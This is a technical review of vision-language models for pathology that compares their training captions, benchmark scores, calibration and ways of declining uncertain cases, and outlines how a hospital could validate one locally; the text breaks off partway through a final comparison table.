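BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million captioned figures in PubMed papers from all areas of medicine. Its training data isn't public, so outsiders can't count the tissue images. If tissue images were as rare as in PathCLIP's 15 million pairs, there would be about 135,000, fewer than PLIP had. BiomedCLIP's text encoder also differs from CLIP's and accepts 256 tokens instead of 77. PubMedCLIP and PMC-CLIP also learned from medical papers.

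### Captions written by models

PathGen-CLIP takes a different approach. Sun and colleagues argue that the public supply of captioned tissue images will soon run out and that many of the images are poor. Journals compress their figures, and a frame from a teaching video is a compressed recording of a slide on a screen. Whole-slide images are sharp and plentiful, but their patches have no captions. The team therefore built four models to write them:

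1. A retrieval model, which finds patches that match a sentence. This is a large CLIP model trained on 700,000 existing pairs from PathCLIP's data, Quilt-1M and PLIP's data.
2. A describer. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, rewrote 30,000 human captions and added details from the pictures. The team then trained an open model, LLaVA, on the results.
3. A corrector. GPT-4 planted errors in good descriptions by adding, deleting or changing statements, and the corrector learned to reverse each edit.
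4. A summariser, which cuts descriptions down to CLIP's limit of 77 tokens.

They applied these models to about 7,300 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection that pairs tumour slides with pathology reports:

1. For each slide, the retrieval model picked the 64 patches closest to the findings in the report, and another 64 closest to a list of features that GPT-4 considered typical of the organ.
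2. These searches favour diseased tissue. To get more variety, the team grouped all the slide's patches by appearance and drew 256 more, spread across the groups.
3. A filter dropped many of the near-duplicates.
4. The describer wrote a caption for each remaining patch. Its instruction named the organ but not the diagnosis.
5. The corrector revised the caption and the summariser shortened it.

The captions in the resulting 1.6 million pairs describe visible features, such as irregular nuclei or disordered cells, more than they name diseases. The describer is built on a language model that tends to recommend seeing a pathologist instead of giving a diagnosis. The team therefore trained PathGen-CLIP first on these pairs, then on the 700,000 human-captioned pairs to teach it diagnostic terms.

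The expertise in the generated captions comes from the earlier human captions and from GPT-4V. The pathologists' reports only influenced which patches the pipeline chose. The pipeline's new contributions are sharper images and captions that describe more visible detail.

### Uneven gains

Sun and colleagues tested all of these models with the same kind of prompt. The table also includes a result that uses no prompts, for which they trained a classifier on each model's frozen image features from labelled CAMELYON16 slides.

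| Model | Training pairs | PCam, prompts (%) | CRC100K, prompts (%) | CAMELYON16 slides, trained classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (base) | 400 million, web | 53.9 | 26.2 | 0.673 |
| PLIP | 208,000 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 0.948 |
| PMC-CLIP | – | 53.8 | 8.7 | – |
| QuiltNet | 1 million | 58.7 | 49.5 | 0.905 |
| PubMedCLIP | – | 65.4 | 31.5 | – |
| PathCLIP | 207,000 | 72.5 | 55.3 | 0.873 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million, all medicine | 84.0 | 29.9 | 0.848 |
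| PathGen-CLIP | 2.3 million | 89.2 | 63.3 | 0.972 |
| PathGen-CLIP-L | 2.3 million | 88.2 | 78.0 | 0.974 |

PathGen-CLIP's 89.2% on PCam is higher than the 85.6% that a probe trained on nearly 300,000 labels reaches using features from CLIP's best overall model, and within a point of the best network that Veeling and colleagues trained on labelled patches. So prompts can work on this test, and PCam's odd labelling rule can account for at most about 11 points of a prompt-based classifier's error.

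The other models improved unevenly. BiomedCLIP gets 84.0% on PCam but only 29.9% on the colorectal test, CRC100K, which is less than 4 points above CLIP. PLIP doubles CLIP's score on CRC100K but does slightly worse than CLIP on PCam. Across the seven medical models of base size, the correlation between PCam and CRC100K scores is only 0.34.

The class names may explain part of this. Most of CRC100K's classes are ordinary tissue components, such as smooth muscle, mucus, fat and debris. A caption in a paper names the disease the image was printed to show and rarely mentions the muscle at the edge. PathGen's descriptions were not written to illustrate a paper, so they were less likely to omit ordinary tissue. Consistent with this, PathGen-CLIP's biggest lead over the next-best earlier model, 19 points, came on a skin test in which 12 of the 16 classes are parts of normal anatomy.

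CLIP's image features are poor for sorting lymph-node slides, and all the pathology and biomedical models in the last column improve on them a lot. But ranking PLIP, QuiltNet, PathCLIP and BiomedCLIP by image features gives the exact reverse of their ranking by zero-shot PCam accuracy. Some of the gaps between neighbours are within the noise, but a second type of slide classifier gave the same order for image features. Expert captions improved the image encoders fairly reliably, but they were much less reliable at teaching the models to link the right words to the right tissue.

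### Quality against quantity

PathCLIP had about a fifth of QuiltNet's training data but beat it on eight of the nine tests that Sun and colleagues ran. Captions from papers are short and edited, while QuiltNet's come from speech, so text quality could explain the result. The comparison covers only two models, though, and PathCLIP's developers ran it.

*Patho-R1* tests whether combining more training data from several sources helps. It matched figures to their captions in 660 scanned textbooks and sets of teaching notes, which yielded about 700,000 pairs. It added these to PathGen-1.6M, Quilt-1M and PathCLIP's data for a total of 3.5 million pairs, then trained a model called Patho-CLIP in two stages, as Sun and colleagues had. On five tissue tests, the base-size Patho-CLIP averaged 75.3%, against 72.0% for PathGen-CLIP. The large versions averaged 76.1% and 74.7%, respectively.

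So adding another 1.2 million pairs and a lot of textbook material raised scores by 1 to 4 points. The gains were also inconsistent. The large Patho-CLIP scored 13 points higher than its PathGen counterpart on the lung test WSSSLUAD and 9 points lower on another. The paper doesn't report results on PCam. In the PathLang benchmark, Patho-CLIP ranked CAMELYON16 slides barely better than chance.

Expert data also doesn't replace the general training that came before it. Ikezogwo and colleagues trained one version of QuiltNet from scratch on their million pairs instead of starting from CLIP. It scored lower than the fine-tuned version on all 12 of their tests, including PCam (49.9% against 64.6%) and the colorectal test (17.4% against 59.6%). It scored higher than OpenAI's original CLIP on six tests and lower on the other six. Ikezogwo and colleagues suggest that a million pairs may not be enough.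 The shapes, colours and ordinary English that CLIP learned from the web seem worth keeping, even for a model used only on tissue images.

### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

Some of the other differences between these models matter as much as their captions. The clearest evidence comes from Ikezogwo and colleagues, who trained two versions of QuiltNet on the same data with image encoders of the same size. One kept OpenAI's text encoder, and the other used the biomedical text encoder from BiomedCLIP.

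| QuiltNet's text encoder | PCam (%) | Colon and rectum (%) | Lung (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 67.9 | 28.7 | 50.7 |
| Biomedical | 53.5 | 59.2 | 81.9 |

Switching the text encoder shifted the colorectal score by about 30 points and the PCam score by 14 in the opposite direction. The two versions probably also started from different pretrained weights. Differences of this size between PLIP and BiomedCLIP therefore can't be attributed only to their training data, which came from Twitter and PubMed respectively.

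Another problem is that Sun and colleagues used one simple prompt template for every model, which is even-handed but may suit some models better than others. BiomedCLIP did not repeat its high PCam score in Ikezogwo and colleagues' test, and PathGen-CLIP has had no similar second test, so it is unclear how robust its score is.

The developers also ran most of the tests themselves. Yuxuan Sun led both the PathCLIP and PathGen projects, and models from those projects have the three highest averages in the PathGen comparison. Patho-CLIP comes first in the *Patho-R1* comparison. This can happen without cheating, because people who know their own model well choose prompts and tests that suit it and put less effort into getting good results from other models.

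In some comparisons, the rival models may be set up incorrectly. PubMedCLIP scored 33.3% on the lung test LC-Lung in Sun and colleagues' evaluation but 86.7% in *Patho-R1*. Its scores in *Patho-R1* are within about 0.6 points of PathCLIP's on all five tests, which looks very much as if the evaluation used PathCLIP's weights for both models. QuiltNet scored 91.0% on the colon test in Sun and colleagues' evaluation but 58.2% in *Patho-R1*.

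Training and test images can come from the same sources too. PCam's images come from CAMELYON16, and open-access papers often print labelled sample patches from well-known datasets. BiomedCLIP may have learned from some of those figures, but this is a guess that outsiders can't check while its training set is private. For their slide-level tests, Sun and colleagues avoided any dataset related to TCGA, the source of their training slides.

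### The chest X-ray precedent

An earlier experiment on chest X-rays was better controlled because it changed only the training and used the same test images throughout. In *Language over Labels*, Wiehe, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,095 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They measured how well a small CLIP model's features supported a classifier for 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart.

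| Image encoder | What they trained on the labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with random weights | linear probe | 0.665 |
| CLIP trained on the web | linear probe | 0.667 |
| CLIP trained on the web | whole encoder | 0.772 |
| CLIP trained on the web, then on reports | linear probe | 0.778 |

Training on web data gave almost no benefit on X-rays, though it does seem to help probes on tissue. After training on the radiology reports, a simple probe on the X-ray features did as well as retraining the whole encoder on labels. About 20,000 image-report pairs gave most of the benefit.

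Wiehe and colleagues got the best results with a batch size of 576, far below CLIP's 32,768, and larger batches did slightly worse. This may be because many captions in a large batch of similar medical images are true of more than one image, but the study didn't test that explanation.

They tested probes, not prompts, so their results don't show whether the model matched words to the right images. They do cite another team's report-trained model, which reached an AUC of 0.794 on MIMIC-CXR with no labels. Radiology has a big advantage here because radiologists write a report for every X-ray, including the normal ones, and mention what is absent, whereas pathologists on Twitter mostly post interesting cases. An automatic labeller also extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from the reports, so a model trained on the reports has learned from the text that defines the right answers.

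### Where prompts do as well as labels

For some pathology tasks, expert captions seem to have closed the gap between prompts and probes. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four controlled tests of pathology models built by other groups. In one test, they used CONCH to distinguish two types of lung cancer (930 slides) and three types of kidney cancer (718 slides). They averaged the patch features on each slide, then classified the average both with prompts and with a linear probe fitted on labelled slides. The balanced accuracies of the two methods differed by about 0.02 on both tasks, within the statistical uncertainty.

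Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompts add no measurable accuracy, and that the value of language lies in the features it shapes during training. The same result is more encouraging for a laboratory with no labels, because prompts give it about the accuracy it would have got from a labelled set. A difference of 0.02 is roughly 19 of the 930 lung slides, so there could still be a small real disadvantage.

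The result doesn't hold for metastasis detection. On CAMELYON16, a slide classifier trained on CONCH features did far better than prompts using the same features. The results differ partly because lung and kidney cancer slides contain plenty of tumour, and expert captions often name the diseases to be identified. Labelled slides also gave less of an advantage in the subtyping test, because Zhang and colleagues' probe used the average of all patches, while the CAMELYON16 classifier could learn which patches to weight most heavily. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test that kind of classifier.

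Common cancers also help. On rare brain tumours, CONCH's prompts fell far behind a trained classifier, so the gap reopens where captions are scarce.

### Showing examples at the moment of use

Expert knowledge could also come in after training, when someone uses the model. General assistants such as ChatGPT accept several images in one request, so a pathologist can include labelled examples with the new patch. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

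Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) tested in-context learning with GPT-4V on 60 PCam patches in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*. They chose the labelled examples either at random or by their similarity to the patch being classified.

| Labelled examples per class | Chosen at random (%) | Most similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
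| 3 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 88.3 |

Without examples, GPT-4V behaved much like a contrastive model with a misplaced cut-off. It identified every tumour patch but also labelled 80% of the normal patches as tumour. On the colorectal test it consistently labelled lymphocytes as tumour, an error that would cause many false alarms in lymph nodes, which are full of lymphocytes. Adding examples removed most of the false alarms, and with ten per class it correctly classified 80% of the normal patches.

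The 88.3% was measured on only 60 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 95%. The lookup searches a labelled collection, so the user needs more than 20 labelled patches. It uses Phikon, an image encoder trained on tissue, to judge which patches are similar, so part of the pathology knowledge comes from Phikon. A linear probe on UNI-2's features does about as well on the full PCam test with only 20 labelled patches, drawn at random. The probe is cheaper and simpler, though the user must be able to write a little code.

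### Assistants without examples in 2026

PCam remains hard for assistants newer than GPT-4V in the published tests. *Med-Agentic* (November 2026) describes an assistant trained to reason with 14 predefined medical capabilities, which classified 52.1% of the 32,768 PCam test patches correctly. The developers kept PCam out of training and fixed the prompts before looking at any output. Four variants trained or set up differently scored between 32.7% and 46.1%.

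Scores that far below 50% on a balanced two-class test can't come from guessing between the two labels. Either the models partly reversed the classes or many of their answers matched neither label. Two clinicians with pathology training checked 2,000 of the patches and judged that the 14 capabilities could express what was needed for 89.3% of them. Accuracy on those patches was only 55.4%, so a lack of suitable concepts explains little of the failure.

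An assistant's performance on pathology slides depends greatly on how it receives them. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 72 combinations of patch size, magnification, number of patches and method of combining the answers. Earlier studies had typically sent the model small patches (224 pixels at 20×) one at a time and taken a vote. Weihrauch and colleagues got much better results by sending 20 large patches (896 pixels at 10×) in a single request.

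| Model and task | Small patches (%) | Large patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, cancer type | 15.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5, organ | 38.1 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer type | 31.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organ | 60.5 | 75.5 |

(GPT-5's small-patch scores come from the voting method. Gemini's come from one joint request, so its gains are due to the patches alone.)

A large patch is about 0.9 mm across and covers 64 times as much tissue as a small one. Weihrauch and colleagues suggest that large patches look more like the textbook figures a general model has probably trained on. A PCam patch is 93 microns across, close to the size that worked worst. Prostate grading, which depends on finer detail, barely improved for Gemini. Weihrauch and colleagues did not test metastasis detection, and 20 random patches would often miss a small deposit.

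General assistants also did better than some trained on pathology. On the cancer-type task, the pathology assistant SlideChat scored 3.3% and Google's MedGemma 1.5 scored 6.2%, according to the benchmark's original paper. Newer general models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. *One state, many questions* (2026) tests two of the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on breast tissue. It also lets Opus 5.5 query Opsis, a specialist pathology model, which is another way to add expert knowledge at the time of use.

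### Right answers without the slide

Some pathology assistants reach high scores by learning patterns in the questions. Zhang and colleagues gave SlideChat 1,227 multiple-choice questions about TCGA slides. It got 74.82% right with the slide and 74.41% without it. The language model that SlideChat is built on got 43.52% without the slide, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. Training on pathology questions and answers therefore added about 31 points, while seeing the slide added less than half a point. Rewording the questions left the accuracy of four assistants about the same but changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy alone isn't enough, and that tests should check whether the answer depends on the image.

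PathMMU, a popular test, may show the same effect. It groups its questions by image source. The table compares the scores of Patho-R1, the textbook-trained assistant from the same paper as Patho-CLIP, with the pathologists' scores that Sun and colleagues list for a small sample of each group.

| Source of the pictures | Pathologists (%) | Patho-R1, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook atlases | 68.3 | 81.7 |
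| Teaching videos | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| PubMed papers | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Social media | 71.5 | 67.9 |
| Classification datasets | 78.9 | 44.6 |

Patho-R1 beats the pathologists on questions from atlases and teaching videos, but trails them by 34 points on images from classification datasets, which the pathologists found easiest. Zhang and colleagues warn that PathMMU draws on the same kinds of sources as the models' training data. A model that had memorised textbook material would do best on atlas questions and worst on plain patches with no published caption, as Patho-R1 does. Each group has only around 200 questions, but a 34-point gap is too large to be chance.

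### Words and examples for the individual patient

Expert text can still help when it describes the specific patient. In another test, Zhang and colleagues predicted survival for 1,633 cancer patients from slide features, with and without the text of each patient's pathology report. They scored the predictions with the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the report raised the C-index by 0.016 for overall survival and 0.019 for the time until the cancer progressed. The gain remained after they deleted the tumour's stage from the reports. But a pathologist has to examine the tissue before writing the report, so the text can't help with diagnosis.

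For metastases, labelled example images have worked far better than any prompt. *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training* (2026) describes a system that uses a few labelled examples to classify a new slide, without training on them. With eight examples, it found 46 of the 49 CAMELYON16 test slides that contain metastases (93.9%) and wrongly flagged one of the 80 normal slides (1.25%). That sensitivity equals that of the best pathologist working without a time limit. The methods PRET beat had trained on 243 slides.

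The PRET paper attributes the result to keeping local detail, so that tiny tumours still affect the classification. The figures are for a single cut-off, probably chosen using the results on the test slides. A hospital would have to choose its own cut-off, and eight examples aren't many for doing that.

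## What the failures mean for clinical use

A hospital considering one of these models has to decide how much weight to give its published scores. In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues doubted that zero-shot scores mean much on tasks like classifying lymph-node tumours, which is a reason to discount the worst scores. They added that CLIP might have as little experience with this task as almost all humans do.

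### Whether zero-shot is a fair test

A separate experiment in the same paper supports this. Five people sorted 3,669 photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog without looking anything up, and got 54% right. One sample photograph per breed raised that to 76%, and a second sample added almost nothing. A person's zero-shot score mostly reflects what they have seen before. By the same logic, CLIP's 63.0% on PCam depends heavily on which captions its developers collected and is a poor measure of how well the method can learn.

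CLIP does no better on a fairer test of learning. A probe trained on its features with about 15 labelled patches per class reaches the same 63%.

PCam is a good test of what someone would get by typing in two diagnoses and trusting the result. Zero-shot classification is meant to work for exactly that user, and a missed metastasis harms the patient even if the model missed it for lack of pathology training. That explanation is also weaker for pathology-trained models, which were trained on many captions about cancer. Most of them still ranked CAMELYON16 slides about as well as chance in the PathLang benchmark.

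The people in the pet experiment could also answer "I don't know", an option CLIP doesn't have. Almost all of their improvement from the first sample photograph came on images they had been unsure about.

### What an average hides

An average over many datasets can hide a failure bad enough to rule out clinical use. Zero-shot CLIP beat a probe on ResNet-50 features on 16 of 27 datasets, but when I average the differences that Radford and colleagues list, CLIP trails by 1.9 points. On PCam it trailed by 19.5 points. If it had matched the probe there, the average deficit would have been 1.2 points, which is 0.7 points smaller. A 20-point gain on photographs of food would more than offset the PCam failure in the average.

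CLIP's average score also depends on which datasets it was tested on. Radford and colleagues call their collection of 27 datasets "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and say that it developed alongside CLIP. Only one of the 27 is pathology. They also say they are confident that CLIP is near chance on many more tasks, so a buyer shouldn't assume that its performance on an untested medical task will be near the average.

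### A softmax always picks a class

The softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so with two classes, the top one always gets at least 50%, even if the image belongs to neither.

The probability can also be higher for an irrelevant picture than for a relevant one. Suppose a lymph-node patch has cosines of 0.30 with the tumour prompt and 0.29 with the healthy prompt. With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, the tumour class gets 73%. Suppose a photograph of a cat has cosines of 0.15 and 0.12. It matches both prompts far worse, but the difference between them is larger, so the tumour class gets 95%. (These cosines are made up, but the arithmetic is CLIP's.)

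A model that must choose from a fixed list of classes will be wrong whenever the correct diagnosis is not on the list. If a pathologist offers only "breast cancer metastasis" and "normal lymph node" and the node contains lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphocytes, both possible answers are wrong.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*, Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of PLIP and QuiltNet on three tissue datasets, using prompts such as "An H&E image of" followed by the class name.

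| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kather (colon and rectum) | PLIP | 57.8 | 74 |
| Kather (colon and rectum) | QuiltNet | 60.4 | 58 |
| PanNuke | PLIP | 56.4 | 76 |
| PanNuke | QuiltNet | 55.6 | 79 |
| DigestPath | PLIP | 80.5 | 74 |
| DigestPath | QuiltNet | 53.4 | 73 |

PLIP's average confidence was about 75% on all three datasets, while its accuracy ranged from 56% to 81%. QuiltNet was least confident on the dataset where it was most accurate. A user could not have told from confidence alone which dataset a model was classifying poorly.

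The standard fix for miscalibrated confidence is temperature scaling, which fits one number on labelled data and divides all the scores by it. This can correct confidence that is too high overall, but it doesn't change which class scores highest, and the fitted number may not suit another hospital. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of handling calibration on eight image-text models, ranking the methods on one dataset and then on others of the same kind of image. In 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive. So the method that works best on a vendor's test data may be among the worst on a customer's data.

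They also tuned the prompts on 16 labelled images per class, replacing the words around the class name with learned vectors. On tissue, tuned PLIP's accuracy was 85.4% on the dataset it was tuned for and averaged 52.8% on two others. Its confidence didn't fall as much as its accuracy, and the typical gap between them grew from 7.0 to 18.6 points. The three datasets differ in more than their stains and scanners, so moving a model between two hospitals would probably hurt its performance less.

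Assistants that answer in words can also state a confidence, but it may be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma to classify colorectal patches and give a confidence from 0 to 100. It gave the same number for 96% of the patches. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.499 on one set of patients and 0.528 on another. Gemma 3, the general model that MedGemma is based on, had an AUC of 0.70.

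MedGemma's problem was partly due to the prompt. When Sinhal and colleagues restructured the instructions, the model's stated confidence became useful for deciding which patches to send to a specialist. Agreement between its answers to five versions of the prompt also helped with this decision. But agreement can mislead. In PathLang, KEEP's answers on CAMELYON16 were consistent but uninformative.

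### Letting a model decline

Two families of methods let a classifier decline to answer, and both need some labelled cases from the hospital that uses them.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for slides unlike any the classifier is meant for. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on CONCH and on TITAN, a related model for whole slides. For each class, the detector averages the prompt embedding with an image embedding from one labelled slide. A new slide's score is its highest similarity to any class, taken before the softmax. In the example above, the cat would score 0.15 and the lymph node 0.30, so a cut-off between them would reject the cat. The detector outperformed 40 others across more than 14,700 slides.

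The method needs no training, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Kahya and colleagues follow convention and set it so that 95% of suitable slides pass, which requires a collection of suitable slides. The method also won't catch ordinary mistakes. A slide of a lymph node with a small metastasis is still a typical lymph-node slide, so it passes the check and the classifier can label it healthy.

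Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty among the offered classes by returning a set of labels instead of one:

1. Take $N$ labelled cases from the hospital and run the model on them.
2. For each case, compute $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the threshold. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is the 95th smallest.
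4. For a new case, return every class whose $1 - p$ is at or below the threshold.

If the new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, the prediction set contains the correct label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, however bad the model is. But a bad model's sets contain too many labels to be useful.

The table shows what this would mean for two patch classifiers, assuming the target is 95%, half the patches are tumour, and the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width. One classifier is 89% accurate, like a good supervised network on PCam, and the other is 63% accurate, like CLIP.

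| Accuracy | Patches that get one label (%) | Patches that get both labels (%) | Single labels that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 84 | 16 | 6 |
| 63% | 21 | 79 | 23 |

When a prediction set contains both labels, a pathologist has to classify the patch. The better classifier would leave 16% of the patches to the pathologist. The classifier with 63% accuracy would leave 79%, and nearly a quarter of its single-label predictions would be wrong. Conformal prediction would therefore be useful for exposing CLIP's weakness on PCam, but it wouldn't make CLIP usable.

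The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. On a lymph-node slide where 50 of 10,000 patches are tumour, a rule that always returns "normal" is right for 99.5% of patches and misses every metastasis. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in skin photographs. With BiomedCLIP and one existing conformal method, the prediction sets contained the right diagnosis for 96.4% of the images the system accepted, but for only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a lesion that can turn into skin cancer.

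Their own method raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0% by setting separate thresholds for the classes most at risk. It uses four separate groups of labelled images, each for a different step, and a fifth for the final test. The thresholds are still not guaranteed to hold on images from a new clinic, so the results there show only how the method performed on the images tested.

A hospital also can't simply use the same few labelled images both to adapt a model and to compute the threshold. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*. The prediction sets shrank, but they contained the right answer less often than the target rate, because the model fits images it has learned from better than new ones. Their fix refits the classifier for every new image and every possible label, treating the image as one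 more example with that label. This kept coverage near the target, with sets about 27% smaller than those from the unadapted model.

### Labels behind zero-shot results

Developers of zero-shot classifiers often use labels to choose between versions and report the best one. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while developing CLIP. They note that these sets often had thousands of labelled examples, which is unrealistic for true zero-shot use.

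Later work has the same weakness, including in PathLang's pooling settings and the cut-off for KEEP's tumour outlines. Sinhal and colleagues chose MedGemma's prompt by comparing five versions on 450 labelled patches. The mean F1 score across the nine classes ranged from 0.213 for the worst prompt to 0.301 for the best. They disclosed this and checked that their main findings held without those patches.

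With the best prompt, accuracy was only 40.6%. Ikezogwo and colleagues' probe on a small CLIP model reached 91.0% on eight of the same tissue types with 1% of the training labels. Someone with hundreds of labelled patches is usually better off using them to train a probe than to choose a prompt.

Choosing the best version on the test set also inflates its score, even if every version is no better than chance. Suppose a developer tests ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 100 slides, half of them cancerous. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. Combining nine prompts with five pooling settings gives 45 versions, and the best will score about 61%. Real versions share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation, but several published zero-shot results on CAMELYON16 are only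 a few points above what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

Training and test data can also overlap, a problem that Zhang and colleagues' review of pathology foundation models lists as unresolved. A hospital can avoid this by testing on its own recent slides, which no developer has seen.

### How many cases a local test needs

Sensitivity is the share of cancerous cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. To estimate a sensitivity of $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about

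$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cancerous cases. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 points, this is

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.05^2} \approx 73$$

Estimating sensitivity to within 3 percentage points requires 203 cases, and estimating it to within 2 points requires 457. If the true sensitivity is 90%, even a 5-point margin requires 139 cases.

Seventy-three cases is a minimum, because the formula gives a slightly low number when sensitivity is close to 100%. If a model catches 69 of 73 metastases (94.5%), an exact calculation gives a range of about 87% to 98.5%, so the true sensitivity could be about 8 points lower than the measured one. The cases also have to come from different patients, because patches from one slide aren't independent. A laboratory that wants to know the sensitivity for micro-metastases needs at least 73 patients with micro-metastases.

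Measuring specificity to the same precision also requires at least 73 healthy cases. If a fifth of a hospital's patients have cancer in their lymph nodes, finding 73 cancerous cases means going through about 365 consecutive patients, which also supplies plenty of healthy ones. The best-known public test set, CAMELYON16, is too small by this standard. It has 49 slides with metastases, so a measured sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which doesn't account for any differences between those slides and another hospital's.

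A reasonable local test would go like this:

1. Fix the model version, the prompts, the cut-off and the pooling rule before testing. If choosing them takes labelled slides, use other slides from other patients.
2. Take consecutive cases from the laboratory's own scanner, so that normal, damaged and awkward slides appear as often as they do in practice.
3. Settle the true answer with something better than the H&E image, such as the cytokeratin stain.
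4. Score whole slides, because a good result on balanced patches can still mean hundreds of false alarms per slide.
5. Compare the result with the score from giving every slide the commonest label.

Keeping training and validation patients separate is easy to get wrong. PathMNIST, the public dataset that Sinhal and colleagues used, splits its images by patch, so the same slides supplied both training and validation patches. A small network trained on it scored 99.7% on the validation patches, which Sinhal and colleagues consider inflated.

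This calculation lowers the value of zero-shot classification, which saves only the labels needed to build a classifier. With a good tissue encoder, those can be as few as 20 labelled patches. Testing the classifier still requires labels, and these are the more expensive set.

### Checking that the image matters

A model can sometimes score well without using the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (July 2026) tested this on assistants that answer in words, giving them the questions from five public pathology benchmarks with and without the images. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models.

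| Model | Without the image (%) | With the image (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.2 | 32.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 34.4 | 47.0 | 12.6 |
| Patho-R1-7B (pathology) | 43.8 | 55.4 | 11.6 |
| PathGen-LLaVA (pathology) | 48.0 | 57.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 46.9 | 68.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 53.5 | 76.0 | 22.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.5% without any tissue images, close to PathGen-LLaVA's score with them. Patho-R1 was made by training Qwen2.5-VL on pathology, which raised its accuracy by 8.4 points with the images and 9.4 points without them. All of the improvement could therefore have come from better guesses about the usual content of pathology questions. The paper calls this the "domain training illusion".

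The paper then removed the questions that several models could answer from the text alone. This and some routine cleaning left fewer than half of the 13,139 questions collected.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, ran a similar control on lymph nodes. They asked 17 models about metastasis on the 129 CAMELYON16 test slides, giving them a blank image, the whole slide, or only the region that experts had outlined as tumour. A model that uses the tissue should do better with the slide than with the blank, and best with the tumour region. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

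The blank-image control means something different for a contrastive model, because the model compares every image with the same prompts and no question wording can give the answer away. With a blank image, it would give every case the same label, and its accuracy would be the share of cases with that label. Several models in PathLang scored exactly that on real slides. The equivalent check is therefore to compare the model's accuracy with that of a constant answer and to look at its AUC.

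### What the developer and the regulators allow

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, which describes the model's purpose and limits, says that any deployed use is out of scope, "whether commercial or not". It also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a restricted setting, without thorough testing in that domain with a fixed list of classes, because CLIP's performance varies so much with the choice of classes. It names AI researchers as the main intended users. The copy of the largest standard CLIP model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 6.4 million downloads in a recent month, so people are evidently building on it despite this advice.

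Medical regulation, unlike a model card, is legally binding. In the United States, software that helps diagnose cancer from tissue images is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it for a stated intended use. The European Union covers such software under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which requires an independent body to assess cancer diagnostics before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical products that need this kind of assessment.

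Both systems expect a manufacturer to state what a product is for and show that it works for that purpose. A classifier with fixed prompts, a fixed cut-off and a fixed pooling rule could in principle meet that requirement like any other software. The requirement is much harder to meet with an open text box, because each new diagnosis a user types creates an untested classifier, and even a synonym can change the answer on most slides.

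In 2021 the FDA authorised its first AI product for pathology, Paige Prostate, for the narrow purpose of pointing pathologists to suspicious areas on prostate biopsies. Research papers rarely give the regulatory status of the models they test, so a buyer who hears that a zero-shot product is authorised should check the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices or ask for the European certificate. The wording of the intended use matters most, because authorisation for one diagnosis wouldn't extend to other prompts typed into the same model.

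### Choosing between the options

The table compares five ways to look for metastases or classify tissue. A laboratory also needs to run the local test described above, whichever software it picks.

| Option | Labels needed to build it | People needed | Example result |
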